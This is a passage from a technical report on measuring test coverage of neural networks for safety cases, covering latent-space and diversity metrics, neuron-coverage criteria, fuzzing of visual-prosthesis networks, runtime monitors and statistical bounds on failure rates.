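The first change is that the encoder gives two numbers per dimension, a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the decoder has to work from a random draw from the normal distribution they define. The draw lands in a slightly different place each time, so neighbouring points have to decode to similar images. The second change is a penalty for each dimension,

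½ × (*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between that distribution and a standard normal one, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty keeps the images close to the origin and stops the encoder from shrinking *σ* to zero, which would turn the VAE back into a plain autoencoder. After successful training, the images as a whole roughly follow a standard normal distribution in each dimension, so an engineer knows what share of them to expect in any interval.

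Dola and colleagues trained a VAE with six dimensions on dSprites, then changed one latent number at a time and decoded the result. Five of the dimensions controlled horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth, which they call a noise dimension, changed nothing, because the encoder gave it a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 for every image, which avoids the penalty but carries no information. With photographs, dimensions rarely match single features this clearly, because one dimension may mix several features and one feature may be spread over several dimensions.

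### Manifold Combination Coverage

In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) proposed counting coverage in the latent space of a VAE. "Manifold" is the mathematical name for the surface within the input space on which realistic images are expected to lie. The tester encodes each test image, keeps only the means, and divides each of the *d* dimensions into *k* sections with equal shares of the data. Then

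coverage = (cells that contain at least one test image) ÷ *k*ᵈ.

The first experiment used handwritten digits and divided each of eight dimensions into three sections, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. A set with 28,000 images of each digit covered 84 percent of the cells, while the images of any single digit covered between 14 and 30 percent. Neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that the tests activate, was about 73 percent for every set, so it could not distinguish a test set containing only the digit 1 from a set containing all ten digits.

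The full set was also ten times as large as each single-digit set, which accounts for some of the difference. The cells were coarse too, since the coverage figures for the ten digits add up to 215 percent, which means a covered cell contained 2.6 different digits on average. A cell can therefore count as covered because it contains a four, even if the network has never been tested on a nine in that cell.

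Byun and colleagues later defined the measure formally and showed how a tester might use it. They encoded 45 digits, deliberately leaving out twos and sixes, into two dimensions with ten sections each. The digits covered 34 of the 100 cells. When they decoded points from the uncovered cells, some of the pictures showed twos and sixes. A tester can therefore see what kinds of input lie in a gap even if the latent dimensions have no names.

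They then tried the measure on nine networks, three for each of three tasks: reading digits, classifying small photographs and predicting a car's steering angle. They divided each of seven dimensions into five or six sections, which gave 78,125 or 279,936 cells. To build a test set, they went through a large pool of images in random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage. The table gives the share of test images that revealed a failure in one type of network, ResNet-32. The last column is for a different method, which selects the images the network is least certain about.

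| Task | Random choice | Manifold coverage | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 8% | 41% |
| Small photographs | 11% | 11–12% | 43% |
| Steering angle | 17% | 31–40% | 56% |

Selecting test images by coverage found fewer failures than random selection on digits and about as many on photographs. It did better only on steering, where the test images came from different circumstances than the training images. The selected steering images also matched the spread of steering angles in the training data more closely than randomly selected ones did. Byun and colleagues see this match as the main advantage of their measure. They point out that sorting by uncertainty requires more images than the team has the resources to label, and that it doesn't measure how good the chosen set is.

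### Input Distribution Coverage

Dola and colleagues developed a measure that also uses a VAE but rejects some images before counting. It has five steps:

1. Reject images that lie outside the distribution the VAE has learned. Their filter gives the encoder a little extra training on the one image in question and records how much the VAE's fit improves. A familiar image gains little, and an unfamiliar one gains a lot.
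2. Encode the remaining images, keep the means and drop the noise dimensions.
3. Reject images at an unusual distance from the origin. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all of a normal distribution lies in a shell around the centre. With five dimensions, the thinnest shell that holds 99.99 percent of it runs from 0.25 to 5.22.
4. Divide each dimension into intervals of equal probability. For four intervals, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
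5. Count t-way combinations, with intervals in place of named values, and divide by the number of combinations that can occur inside the shell.

In their demonstration on dSprites, the filter rejected one of four images because it was entirely black. The other three covered 11 of the 20 intervals, or 55 percent. Two more images, decoded from points in the nine uncovered intervals, raised coverage to 100 percent.

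To see how the two measures differ, suppose a VAE has three useful dimensions and the tester splits each one at zero.

| Image | First | Second | Third | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | −0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | − + + |
| Pedestrian B | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | − + + |
| Cyclist | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.7 | + − + |
| Empty road | 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | + + − |
| Static from a broken camera | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | − − − |

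There are 2³ = 8 cells. Manifold Combination Coverage has no filter, so it counts the static, and coverage is 4/8, or 50 percent. Without the static, coverage would be 3/8, because the two pedestrians share a cell.

There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of signs. If the filter in Input Distribution Coverage works, it rejects the static, and the other four images cover 9 of the 12 pairs, or 75 percent. If the filter fails, the static adds the three missing pairs and coverage rises to 100 percent. The result depends heavily on the filter because an encoder gives even a meaningless image a position. Filtering 10,000 digits took more than two hours, while the other steps took seconds.

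Counting t-way combinations makes larger latent spaces practical. One of the VAEs that Dola and colleagues trained on small photographs had 63 useful dimensions. Dividing each dimension into 20 intervals gives more than 10⁸¹ cells across all 63 dimensions, but only about 318 million three-way combinations. Manifold Combination Coverage needs a latent space with few dimensions, and Byun and colleagues accept that this makes it less sensitive to fine detail.

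### Does latent-space coverage measure variety?

Because dSprites records the true features of every image, Dola and colleagues could compare two ways of enlarging a test set. They either added images with a feature value that the set lacked, such as a new size, or added about nine times as many images with values it already had. Adding new values raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Rotation was the exception because a square looks the same after every quarter turn, so many of the new rotations produced images already in the set.

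They also divided a test set of handwritten digits by tilt. The left-leaning digits covered 36 percent of triples, the right-leaning ones 33 percent and the whole set 59 percent. Mutation testing, which checks whether tests can distinguish a network from deliberately damaged copies, gave the left-leaning digits the same perfect score as the whole set. A tester who relied on that score would not have noticed that half of the handwriting styles were missing.

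Their evidence on faults is much weaker. They report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of images the network misclassified. But they built each test set by adding images to the previous one, interval by interval, so neither coverage nor the number of misclassified images could fall, and the total number of images would have correlated just as well.

The coverage figure also depends on the VAE. Three types of VAE trained on the same small photographs had 11, 25 and 63 useful dimensions. With 20 intervals per dimension, they have 1.3 million, 18 million and 318 million triples before any exclusions. Dola and colleagues found that the same test images had significantly higher coverage with some types than with others, and they recommend choosing a VAE whose latent space closely follows the standard normal distribution. A safety case that quotes latent-space coverage therefore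 has to name the VAE and the number of intervals, and coverage figures from different VAEs cannot be compared.

A VAE can also lose details that the tested network receives. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Dola and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels to train the VAE faster. The networks under test received images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the VAE had about 2 percent as many pixels. A distant pedestrian could disappear at that size, and the latent space could not then record whether one was there.

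### Geometric diversity

A tester can also measure how different the images in a set are from one another, without dividing the space into items. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, do this with VGG-16, an existing network that had learned to classify objects in ImageNet. They run each test image through VGG-16, take the activations of a late layer as the image's features and scale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the matrix *V* has one row of features per image, then

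geometric diversity = det(*VV*ᵀ).

The score is the squared volume of the box that the rows span, where each row holds one image's features. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while the nearly identical pair (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.01. A set with two identical rows always scores 0, so the tester has to remove duplicates first.

The score is also 0 if a set has more images than features, because the rows can't all be linearly independent. For larger sets, Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest taking features from an earlier layer, which has more. A more basic limitation is that geometric diversity has no fixed total, so a tester can say that one set of 200 images is more diverse than another, but not that either is 80 percent complete or which images are missing. Comparisons between sets of different sizes are also unreliable, because each added image multiplies the score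 by a factor that may be above or below 1.

### Diversity and neuron coverage as predictors of faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether diverse test sets find more faults. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor neuron coverage correlated significantly with the number of misclassified images. The researchers argue that this number is the wrong target, because many errors have the same cause and a tester gains little from finding the same problem repeatedly.

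They therefore estimated the number of distinct faults by grouping similar errors. They described each misclassified image by its VGG-16 features, its correct class and the class the network gave it, then used a clustering program to group the images. They counted each group as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check this, they retrained two networks on 85 percent of the images in each of the ten largest groups, one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67 and 69 percent of the held-back images in the same group, but only 28 and 30 percent of the images in other groups. The groups therefore seem to correspond, imperfectly, to separate problems.

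The main experiment covered four data sets and five types of network. It used 60 random test sets of each size from 100 to 1,000 images. For each size, the Spearman correlation was calculated between each measure and the number of faults found. This correlation compares rankings and would be 1 if a more diverse set always found more faults. The table gives the range over five set sizes.

| Images | Network | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage |
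|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 12-layer network | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
| Digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 0.26 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1 | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | LeNet-4 | 0.26 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.25 |

The correlations between geometric diversity and faults found are all positive, while those for neuron coverage change sign from one set size to the next. But a correlation of 0.3 is modest. If a tester picked two of the random sets and guessed that the more diverse one had revealed more faults, the guess would be right roughly 60 percent of the time. Random sets of the same size probably differ little in diversity, so the correlation might be stronger for sets deliberately made diverse.

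The design may also favour geometric diversity, because VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity score and the fault groups. A set that is spread out in those features tends to reach more groups whatever the network's real problems are. To address a version of this objection, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, both correctly and incorrectly classified, and checked whether sets that reached more of those clusters also found more faults. They found no significant positive correlation, which weakens the objection but does not rule it out. Calculating diversity with a second, unrelated encoder would test this more directly.

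Other diversity measures have done less well. Aghababaeyan and colleagues dropped one based on file compression, which took about an hour to compute for 100 images and did not rise when they added more classes. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, tested four measures, including the compression measure, on simulated driving and found that the measures had zero, weak or inconsistent correlations with the number of bugs.

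Neelofar and Aleti propose a different measure that starts from named features of each driving scenario. A program selects the features that best separate failed tests from passed ones, projects the scenarios onto a flat map and measures the area they occupy. They report a strong correlation between their measures and the number of bugs, but some of it may arise because the program uses the test results to draw the map. The method also needs an expert to name the features, so it doesn't help with raw images.

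### Conditions that nobody collected

Suppose a team's development data contain no snow. If the VAE learns from the same images, none of its dimensions will represent snow, so the combinations to be covered will not include it. A test set without snow can then reach full coverage.

Adding snowy images to the test set doesn't reveal the gap either. Under Input Distribution Coverage, the filter will probably reject them as out of distribution, so they don't add to the coverage figure. Under Manifold Combination Coverage, the encoder still places them in a cell, perhaps one with pictures of pale concrete, and they count towards that cell.

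Dola and colleagues see the filter as a strength because it keeps unrealistic images from inflating coverage. They argue that the training data implicitly define the features that matter and can replace the missing input specification. However, as with Banks and Ashmore's low-level requirements, the specification then has the same gaps as the data, and a measure derived from that data cannot detect them.

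Dola and colleagues come closest to a reply when they observe that a latent space can represent variety that no single training image contains. They cite research in which generative models recombined the features of human faces into realistic new faces. A VAE that has learned from foggy days and clear nights might therefore have a region for foggy nights, and a tester would notice if that region were empty. That would help with new combinations of familiar features, but not with a feature missing from the training data, such as snow. The twos and sixes that Byun and colleagues recovered were also familiar to the VAE, which had learned from all ten digits; only the test set lacked those two.

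A test set can also score well on coverage while lacking rare conditions that the team did collect, because intervals of equal probability give common conditions most of the space. With 20 intervals per dimension, each one holds about 5 percent of the images. If foggy nights make up 0.5 percent of the development data, they may share all their intervals with more common scenes, and a test set could cover every one of those intervals without including a foggy night.

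An encoder trained on other data avoids part of the problem. VGG-16 was trained on a much broader collection of images, so its features may well distinguish snow from concrete even if the team has never photographed snow. Geometric diversity would then rise when the team added snowy images. But the team couldn't use the score to discover that snow was missing, because geometric diversity doesn't compare the dataset with a full set of conditions it should cover.

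The images that a filter rejects are worth keeping because a person can sort them into broken images, which the team can discard, and valid images of conditions that the development data lack. The number rejected depends on the filter. When Dola and colleagues ran three filters on the same 2,000 generated images, the filters accepted 1,686, 1,845 and 1,628. To set the threshold of their main filter for small photographs, they had used obviously foreign examples, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and random noise. A snowy road looks much more like an ordinary road than any of these do, so a filter set this way could accept it as familiar.

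## How do testers measure coverage of the network's behaviour?

A test set has to exercise the network's behaviour as well as cover the range of inputs. Testers can measure coverage of behaviour over the responses the requirements call for, the outputs the network produces, and the activity of its neurons. High coverage on one measure does not imply high coverage on the others. For example, if a faulty pedestrian detector answered "no pedestrian" to every image, the tests might include images requiring each response but would exercise only one of the two possible outputs.

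### Required responses

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the required response for a network that looks for one type of runway sign while an aircraft taxis. If the sign is in the image, the response is a hit when both the box and the label are correct, and a miss otherwise. Other software uses the hits and misses from several images to decide whether to confirm the sign. Tests have to include sequences as well as single images because a run of misses suppresses the alert, even if one miss may do no harm.

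These definitions apply only to images that contain the sign. SCSC uses "negation" for tests in which the right answer is that the object is absent. For the sign detector, these could be images of an empty taxiway or of a different sign. Some safety cases include a separate requirement for negative cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. That safety case requires the recognition component to reject inputs that do not resemble its training data, so that the car does not brake unnecessarily.

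Testers can easily inflate a test count with negation tests, because these take little effort to produce. Ten thousand pictures of empty road all count as negation tests for a pedestrian detector, but a detector that mistakes upright objects for people would pass every one. Pictures of postboxes, statues and shop dummies would test it much harder. Testers could treat each kind of object as an item to cover and report how many the tests include, but they would first have to think of the kinds.

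### Outputs

Outputs are easier to count because the tester needs neither labels nor access to the inside of the network. If a network predicts steering angles between −30 and 30 degrees, a tester can divide the range into twelve sections of five degrees. A drive along a motorway might produce outputs in only the middle two, or 17 percent of the sections. The outer sections may be empty because the tests contain no sharp bends, or because the network never steers sharply even when it should. Running the network on images of sharp bends would show which reason applies.

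### Neurons

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017. It is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Several later metrics use more of the information in each activation. The table gives invented activations for four ReLU neurons in one layer on three test images. Each neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 1 over the training data.

| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
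|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, neurons A, B and D count as covered, so neuron coverage is 75 percent. With a threshold of 0, the first image alone activates all four neurons, so coverage is 100 percent. Rueß and Burton object that a single test case can satisfy neuron coverage in this trivial way. How easily this happens depends on the network and the threshold.

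K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections and measures the fraction of sections that the tests reach. With *k* = 4, the sections meet at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The tests reach two sections for each of the four neurons, so coverage is 8/16, or 50 percent. The value 1.3 doesn't count because it lies outside the training range.

Boundary coverage counts only values outside that range. Each of the four neurons has two items to cover, one for a value above its range and one for a value below, so the 1.3 covers 1/8 of the items, or 12.5 percent. No test could raise this figure above 50 percent here, because a ReLU neuron's output never falls below 0. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper items, so it is 1/4, or 25 percent. Top-*k* coverage counts the neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer in at least one test. With *k*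 = 1, those are A and D, so coverage is 50 percent.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC to pairs of neurons. The "condition" is a neuron in one layer and the "decision" is a neuron in the next. Tests cover a pair if they include two inputs between which the condition and decision neurons both change but the other neurons in the condition's layer do not. A neuron can change in sign, by switching between active and inactive, or in value, by rising or falling far enough. This gives four variants, named with the condition first: sign-sign, sign-value, value-sign and value-value. The number of pairs is the product of the two layers' sizes, so two layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 pairs.

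Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, computed these metrics on standard test sets. They grouped neurons into feature maps to keep MC/DC manageable. The table shows three of their networks: one recognises digits, one classifies small photographs, and one estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to a runway's centre line.

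| Metric | Digits (LeNet-5) | Photographs (ResNet20) | Runway (TinyTaxiNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67% | 14% | 53% |
| K-multisection, *k* = 10 | 91% | 99% | 62% |
| K-multisection, *k* = 1,000 | 59% | 71% | 44% |
| Boundary | 0.6% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| MC/DC, sign-sign | 11% | 25% | 28% |
| MC/DC, value-value | 15% | 99.6% | 47% |

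Boundary coverage is low because the test images closely resemble the training images. Usman and colleagues take the low figures for the runway network as a sign that the 7,386 simulated test images may not exercise the network enough. But they point out in another example that an uncovered neuron may be unnecessary. A tester can check this by running the training data through the network. If the training data never activate the neuron either, more tests of the same kind are unlikely to activate it.

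Usman and colleagues also built sets of 800 digits that contained between one and ten of the digit classes. Of 14 combinations of metric and setting, 11 scored highest on the set with all ten classes. The other three gave every set the same score, which was 0 for two MC/DC variants and 100 percent for neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. Most of the metrics can therefore detect a gross lack of variety, although counting the labels would also reveal it.

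### Surprise adequacy

K-multisection and boundary coverage use the training data only to set a range for each neuron. Surprise adequacy makes a more direct link to experience. It scores a test input by how far its activations lie from those that the training data produced. The tester runs the training data through the network, records the activations in a chosen layer, does the same for the test input and calculates a distance. One version, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

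surprise = √((*a* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*)).

Here *a* is the list of activations for the test input, *μ* is their average over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each neuron varies and how much each pair varies together.

Suppose the activations of two neurons have a correlation of 0.9 over the training data. An image that puts both activations one standard deviation above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0 from the training mean. If one is instead a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is 4.5. Neither activation is unusual for its own neuron, so metrics that treat neurons separately would miss the difference.

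The score has no upper limit, so to turn it into a coverage metric, the tester picks a lower and an upper bound, divides the range between them into buckets and calculates the share of buckets that contain a test. With five equal buckets between 0 and 5, the two images above fill the second and the fifth, so surprise coverage is 40 percent. A set with high surprise coverage contains inputs that range from familiar to very odd. A bucket records how far an input is from the training data but not in which direction. An image of snow and an image taken through a cracked lens could therefore fall into the same bucket, and either one would cover it.

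### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

Early work generally assumed that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up. The typical testing method depends on this assumption. A program alters a few starting images, keeps the altered images that raise coverage, and repeats this until coverage reaches a target or computing time runs out. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers published since 2017, lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

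Doubts about coverage metrics appeared within two years of the first one. In 2020, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated tests designed to increase neuron coverage. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, these tests could become less natural as coverage rose, and coverage could even correlate negatively with fault detection. Other studies found that higher coverage was not reliably associated with better networks, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no consistent correlation between neuron coverage and distinct faults. Meanwhile, ISO/IEC (2020) included a section on coverage measures for neural networks in its guidance on testing AI-based systems.

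In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which was meant to correct the faults of the earlier metrics. It has no thresholds or sections, and it takes account of how neurons vary together. For a layer with *m* neurons,

NLC = (sum of the absolute values of all entries in the covariance matrix) ÷ *m*²,

and the figure for the network is the sum over its layers. In the original experiments, NLC outperformed the other metrics.

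Kim and colleagues re-examined NLC in 2026 and argue that it is not a coverage metric. Adding a test should never lower coverage, but it can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four values give 100 if 10 and −10 come first, and 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first.

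To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times. The lowest score was up to 4.2 percent below the highest for small photographs, and up to 10.4 percent below for ImageNet. In every network, the last layer contributed more than 89 percent of the total, so the sum reflects very little of what happens in earlier layers. Because NLC has no maximum, testers cannot use the score to work out what share they have covered or to decide when to stop testing.

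Kim and colleagues' criticism of the original experiments is less conclusive. Yuan and colleagues judged metrics by whether they ranked test sets in a presumed order of quality. For example, they presumed that a standard test set was better than a set of images with small adversarial changes that left the network's answers the same. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of set on 101 deliberately damaged copies of a network. The standard set exposed 44 of them and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is tiny, and Kim and colleagues seem to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 of its 10,000 images. Still, the result shows that the presumed order should not be taken for granted.

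Two of the reviewers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped invent surprise adequacy, a competing measure. The reviewers' arithmetic is easy to check, however, and their main recommendations don't favour any one metric. They recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, and judging metrics by how their values change across test sets that reveal different numbers of real or artificial faults.

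### Eleven metrics on a visual implant

*Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics by the safety violations they helped to find. It tested networks for visual prostheses, implants that give blind people some sight by stimulating the retina or the brain. The network converts a camera image into the electrical pulses that each electrode should deliver. Too much charge can damage tissue.

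An output is unsafe if it breaks any of four limits. Each pulse has to fit into the time its frequency allows, and the charge per electrode, the total current and the number of active electrodes each have a maximum. For the retinal implant, these maximums were 0.628 microcoulombs, 6 milliamperes and 100 of the 225 electrodes. A program can check all four limits without knowing the right output for the image.

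The search worked much like Guo and colleagues' method. The program rotated, blurred or otherwise altered an image, recorded any violation and kept the altered image for further changes if it raised coverage. Downing and colleagues tried eleven coverage metrics. Five counted neurons, one counted pixel values, one counted image features, one counted outputs, and three measured how close the outputs came to the safety limits or how far they went past them. Four other strategies used no coverage metric. Every strategy ran for the same length of time, and the results were averages over three simulated users and six sets of starting images.

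The two best metrics work on outputs:

- Output coverage divides the range of each output, such as the pulse amplitude at one electrode, into equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. It is k-multisection coverage with outputs in place of neurons.
- Violation-proportion coverage first divides each safety-related quantity by its limit. A two-millisecond pulse of 157 microamperes delivers 0.314 microcoulombs, half the retinal limit, so its proportion is 0.5. At 400 microamperes, the proportion is 1.27, which is a violation. The metric divides the range of proportions into sections and counts those the tests reach, for each electrode or for the whole implant.

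Downing and colleagues scored each strategy by how many violations it found and how diverse they were, because a program can produce thousands of violations by making tiny changes to one bad image. One of the strategies without a coverage metric did this, finding a great many violations with very low diversity. On the combined score, the two output metrics beat the neuron metrics and random images for both the retinal and the cortical networks.

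The comparison favours the winning metrics in two ways. Violation-proportion coverage rewards the search for approaching the same safety limits that define success, and the researchers tuned the settings of their new metrics in pilot runs but took the neuron metrics' settings from earlier papers. Still, a tester who knows the safety limits has good reason to use them, and neuron metrics cannot take them into account.

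The search also showed that one repair, penalising long pulses during training, reduced charge violations in a retinal network but increased violations of the total current limit. Two of the cortical variants were less likely than the original to activate too many electrodes, but all the networks still produced some violations.

A team that tests pedestrian detectors cannot simply copy this method. The implant's numerical limits apply to every image, but whether a detector's box is correct depends on whether the image shows a pedestrian there. The team can measure output coverage by the position and size of the boxes, but it still needs labels to find errors.

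### What the network learned and what it should have learned

Even a perfect activation metric would measure only how far the tests exercise what the network learned, which may differ from what it should have learned. It would not measure whether the outputs are correct, so a test that the network fails could add as much coverage as one it passes.

A test set can reach full coverage by some measures without exposing a serious fault. Usman and colleagues showed this by planting a fault in a digit-recognition network. They added a small white square to 600 of 60,000 training images, so that the network learned to answer "7" whenever the square appeared. The network was 98.6 percent accurate on ordinary digits but only 10.4 percent accurate on digits with the square, and most of those correct answers were presumably real sevens. Test sets of 1,000 ordinary digits reached 100 percent neuron coverage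 with a threshold of 0, and 100 percent value-value MC/DC, without including any images with the square.

When Usman and colleagues replaced up to a tenth of the ordinary digits with images that had the square, coverage rose for only five of the 14 combinations of metric and setting and fell for four. K-multisection and boundary coverage were among those that rose, so these metrics may help a tester who already has such images recognise their value.

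Missing knowledge is even harder to detect than a planted fault. If the people who labelled the training images never marked wheelchair users as pedestrians, the network may have no neurons that respond to them, just as a network developed without images of fog may have none that respond to fog. Testers could find the gap only through a requirement that mentions wheelchair users or a test set that someone else labelled correctly.

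Another problem is that neural coverage does not directly measure whether a system avoids accidents. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that it provides limited evidence about the safety of a whole system, because requirements such as avoiding collisions concern objects, their positions and their movements. One of these colleagues, Lei Ma, was the first author of the 2018 paper that introduced k-multisection and boundary coverage. Zheng and colleagues want systems to build an explicit model of the objects around them, so that testers can measure coverage of behaviour in terms of those objects and how they move.

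### Other uses of activation coverage

Ashmore and Banks propose five uses for neuron metrics that do not depend on the metrics showing that testing is complete. The most relevant to input coverage is comparing how training data and verification data activate the network's neurons. One way would be to list the sections of each neuron's range that each data set reaches. Sections that only the training data reach indicate learned behaviour that the tests leave out, while those that only the verification data reach indicate inputs that the network processes in a way it never did in training. Two data sets can match on every named condition and still reach different sections, for example because they came from different cameras and one produces sharper images.

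The same lists can help a team decide what to collect. If a thousand new images reach no new sections, they may add little to the training data, though rare and important scenes can also fail to reach new sections. If some sections remain empty, a program can generate images that reach them, and the team can label the realistic ones and add them to the training data.

Ashmore and Banks also suggest that a team with two equally accurate networks could choose the one that its tests cover better. This is the weakest of the five proposals, because the ranking can depend on the settings. Usman and colleagues ran two digit-recognition networks on the same test images. The smaller network had higher neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 (100 percent against 96 percent), but lower coverage with a threshold of 0.75 (24 percent against 67 percent).

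The remaining use is monitoring in service. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, designed a monitor that summarises each layer by a few features, so it does not have to track every neuron. A statistical method extracts these features from the neurons' values on the training data, and each feature's range is divided into intervals. A table gives the probability of each interval, given the intervals that the input reached in the previous layer. In their example with handwritten digits, six features with two intervals each represent three layers, the first of which has 5,408 neurons.

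The monitor checks for two warning signs. The first is an input that produces a combination of intervals that rarely or never occurred in training, so the network's output for it may be unreliable. The second is a mix of combinations that drifts away from the training data over a longer period, which suggests that the surroundings have changed. Berthier and colleagues also use the intervals as items for a coverage metric, so a team could use them for both testing and monitoring.

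A car with such a monitor could slow down when the network's activations become unfamiliar. But if fog hides a pedestrian so completely that the network reacts as it would to an empty road, the activations are familiar and the monitor doesn't trigger. The car would need another source of information, such as a visibility sensor, to slow down in this case.

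## What failure rate can a covered test set support?

A safety case usually needs a claim about how often something fails, such as "the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000". Coverage does not measure how often the network fails, since it is the same whether the network passes every test or fails every one.

To get a failure rate, an engineer needs two numbers for each cell of the input space: the chance *p*ᵢ of meeting the cell in use, and the chance *f*ᵢ that the network fails in it. Then

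overall failure probability = Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ.

The pedestrian detector's true miss rate of 0.38 percent came from this sum over three kinds of scene. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* defines failure probability in the same way, but over single inputs. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so *f* is 0 or 1 for each input, and the only randomness is in which inputs occur.

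For a cell without tests, *f*ᵢ is unknown and could be 1. If the untested cells make up 2 percent of use, they alone could cause a failure rate of 2 percent. Counting the untested cells does not give their share of use, because 5 percent of the cells could account for almost none of it or for half of it.

### The bound from tests without a failure

Suppose a network passes *n* independent tests. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

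(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure among the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

If a team divides its ODD into 100 cells and runs 30 tests in each without a failure, coverage is 100 percent, but the upper bound on the failure probability in each cell is 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. That bound holds only for one cell at a time. If the true rate were 9.5 percent everywhere, about five of the 100 cells would still pass all their tests by chance. A bound that holds for all the cells at once, with the same confidence, is about 22 percent.

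If the team instead draws its 3,000 tests at random in operating proportions and finds no failures, the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.1 percent. This is much lower for the same effort, but it applies to average use. A cell that makes up 0.1 percent of use would receive about three tests, which leave a bound of 63 percent for that cell. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) similarly warn that a network with an error rate of 1 percent could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population.

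Whether the balanced tests also support an overall claim depends on how often each cell occurs in use. If all 100 cells are equally common, the test set matches use and the 0.1 percent bound applies. If one cell makes up 90 percent of use, only 30 tests come from that cell, and the overall failure rate could be as high as 8.6 percent. The 30 tests must also be drawn at random from their cell, because a network can fail in one part of a cell and work in the rest.

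### How many tests a target needs

A "demand" is one occasion when the system has to act, such as when a pedestrian steps into the road. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand with 95 percent confidence, a team needs about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. For 10⁻⁹, it needs three billion. At one test a minute, the first target takes 208 days and the second takes 5,700 years.

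Goldman and Tsotsos list the limits that the International Electrotechnical Commission sets for four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate limits for equipment used occasionally and equipment used continuously. The other columns show the results of applying the 3/*n* rule to those limits.

| Level | Failures per use | Clean tests needed | Failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
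| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

A well-funded test programme can meet even the strictest level for a system used only occasionally. A perception network in a moving vehicle works continuously, so the hourly limits apply to it.

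### What the calculation assumes

The bound requires independent samples, known operating proportions, correct labels and an unchanged network. In practice, teams struggle with all four.

Frames from the same video are not independent tests. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames are 100 seconds of driving. If they show 20 encounters with pedestrians, and the network tends to get an encounter entirely right or entirely wrong, the team has about 20 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 14 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

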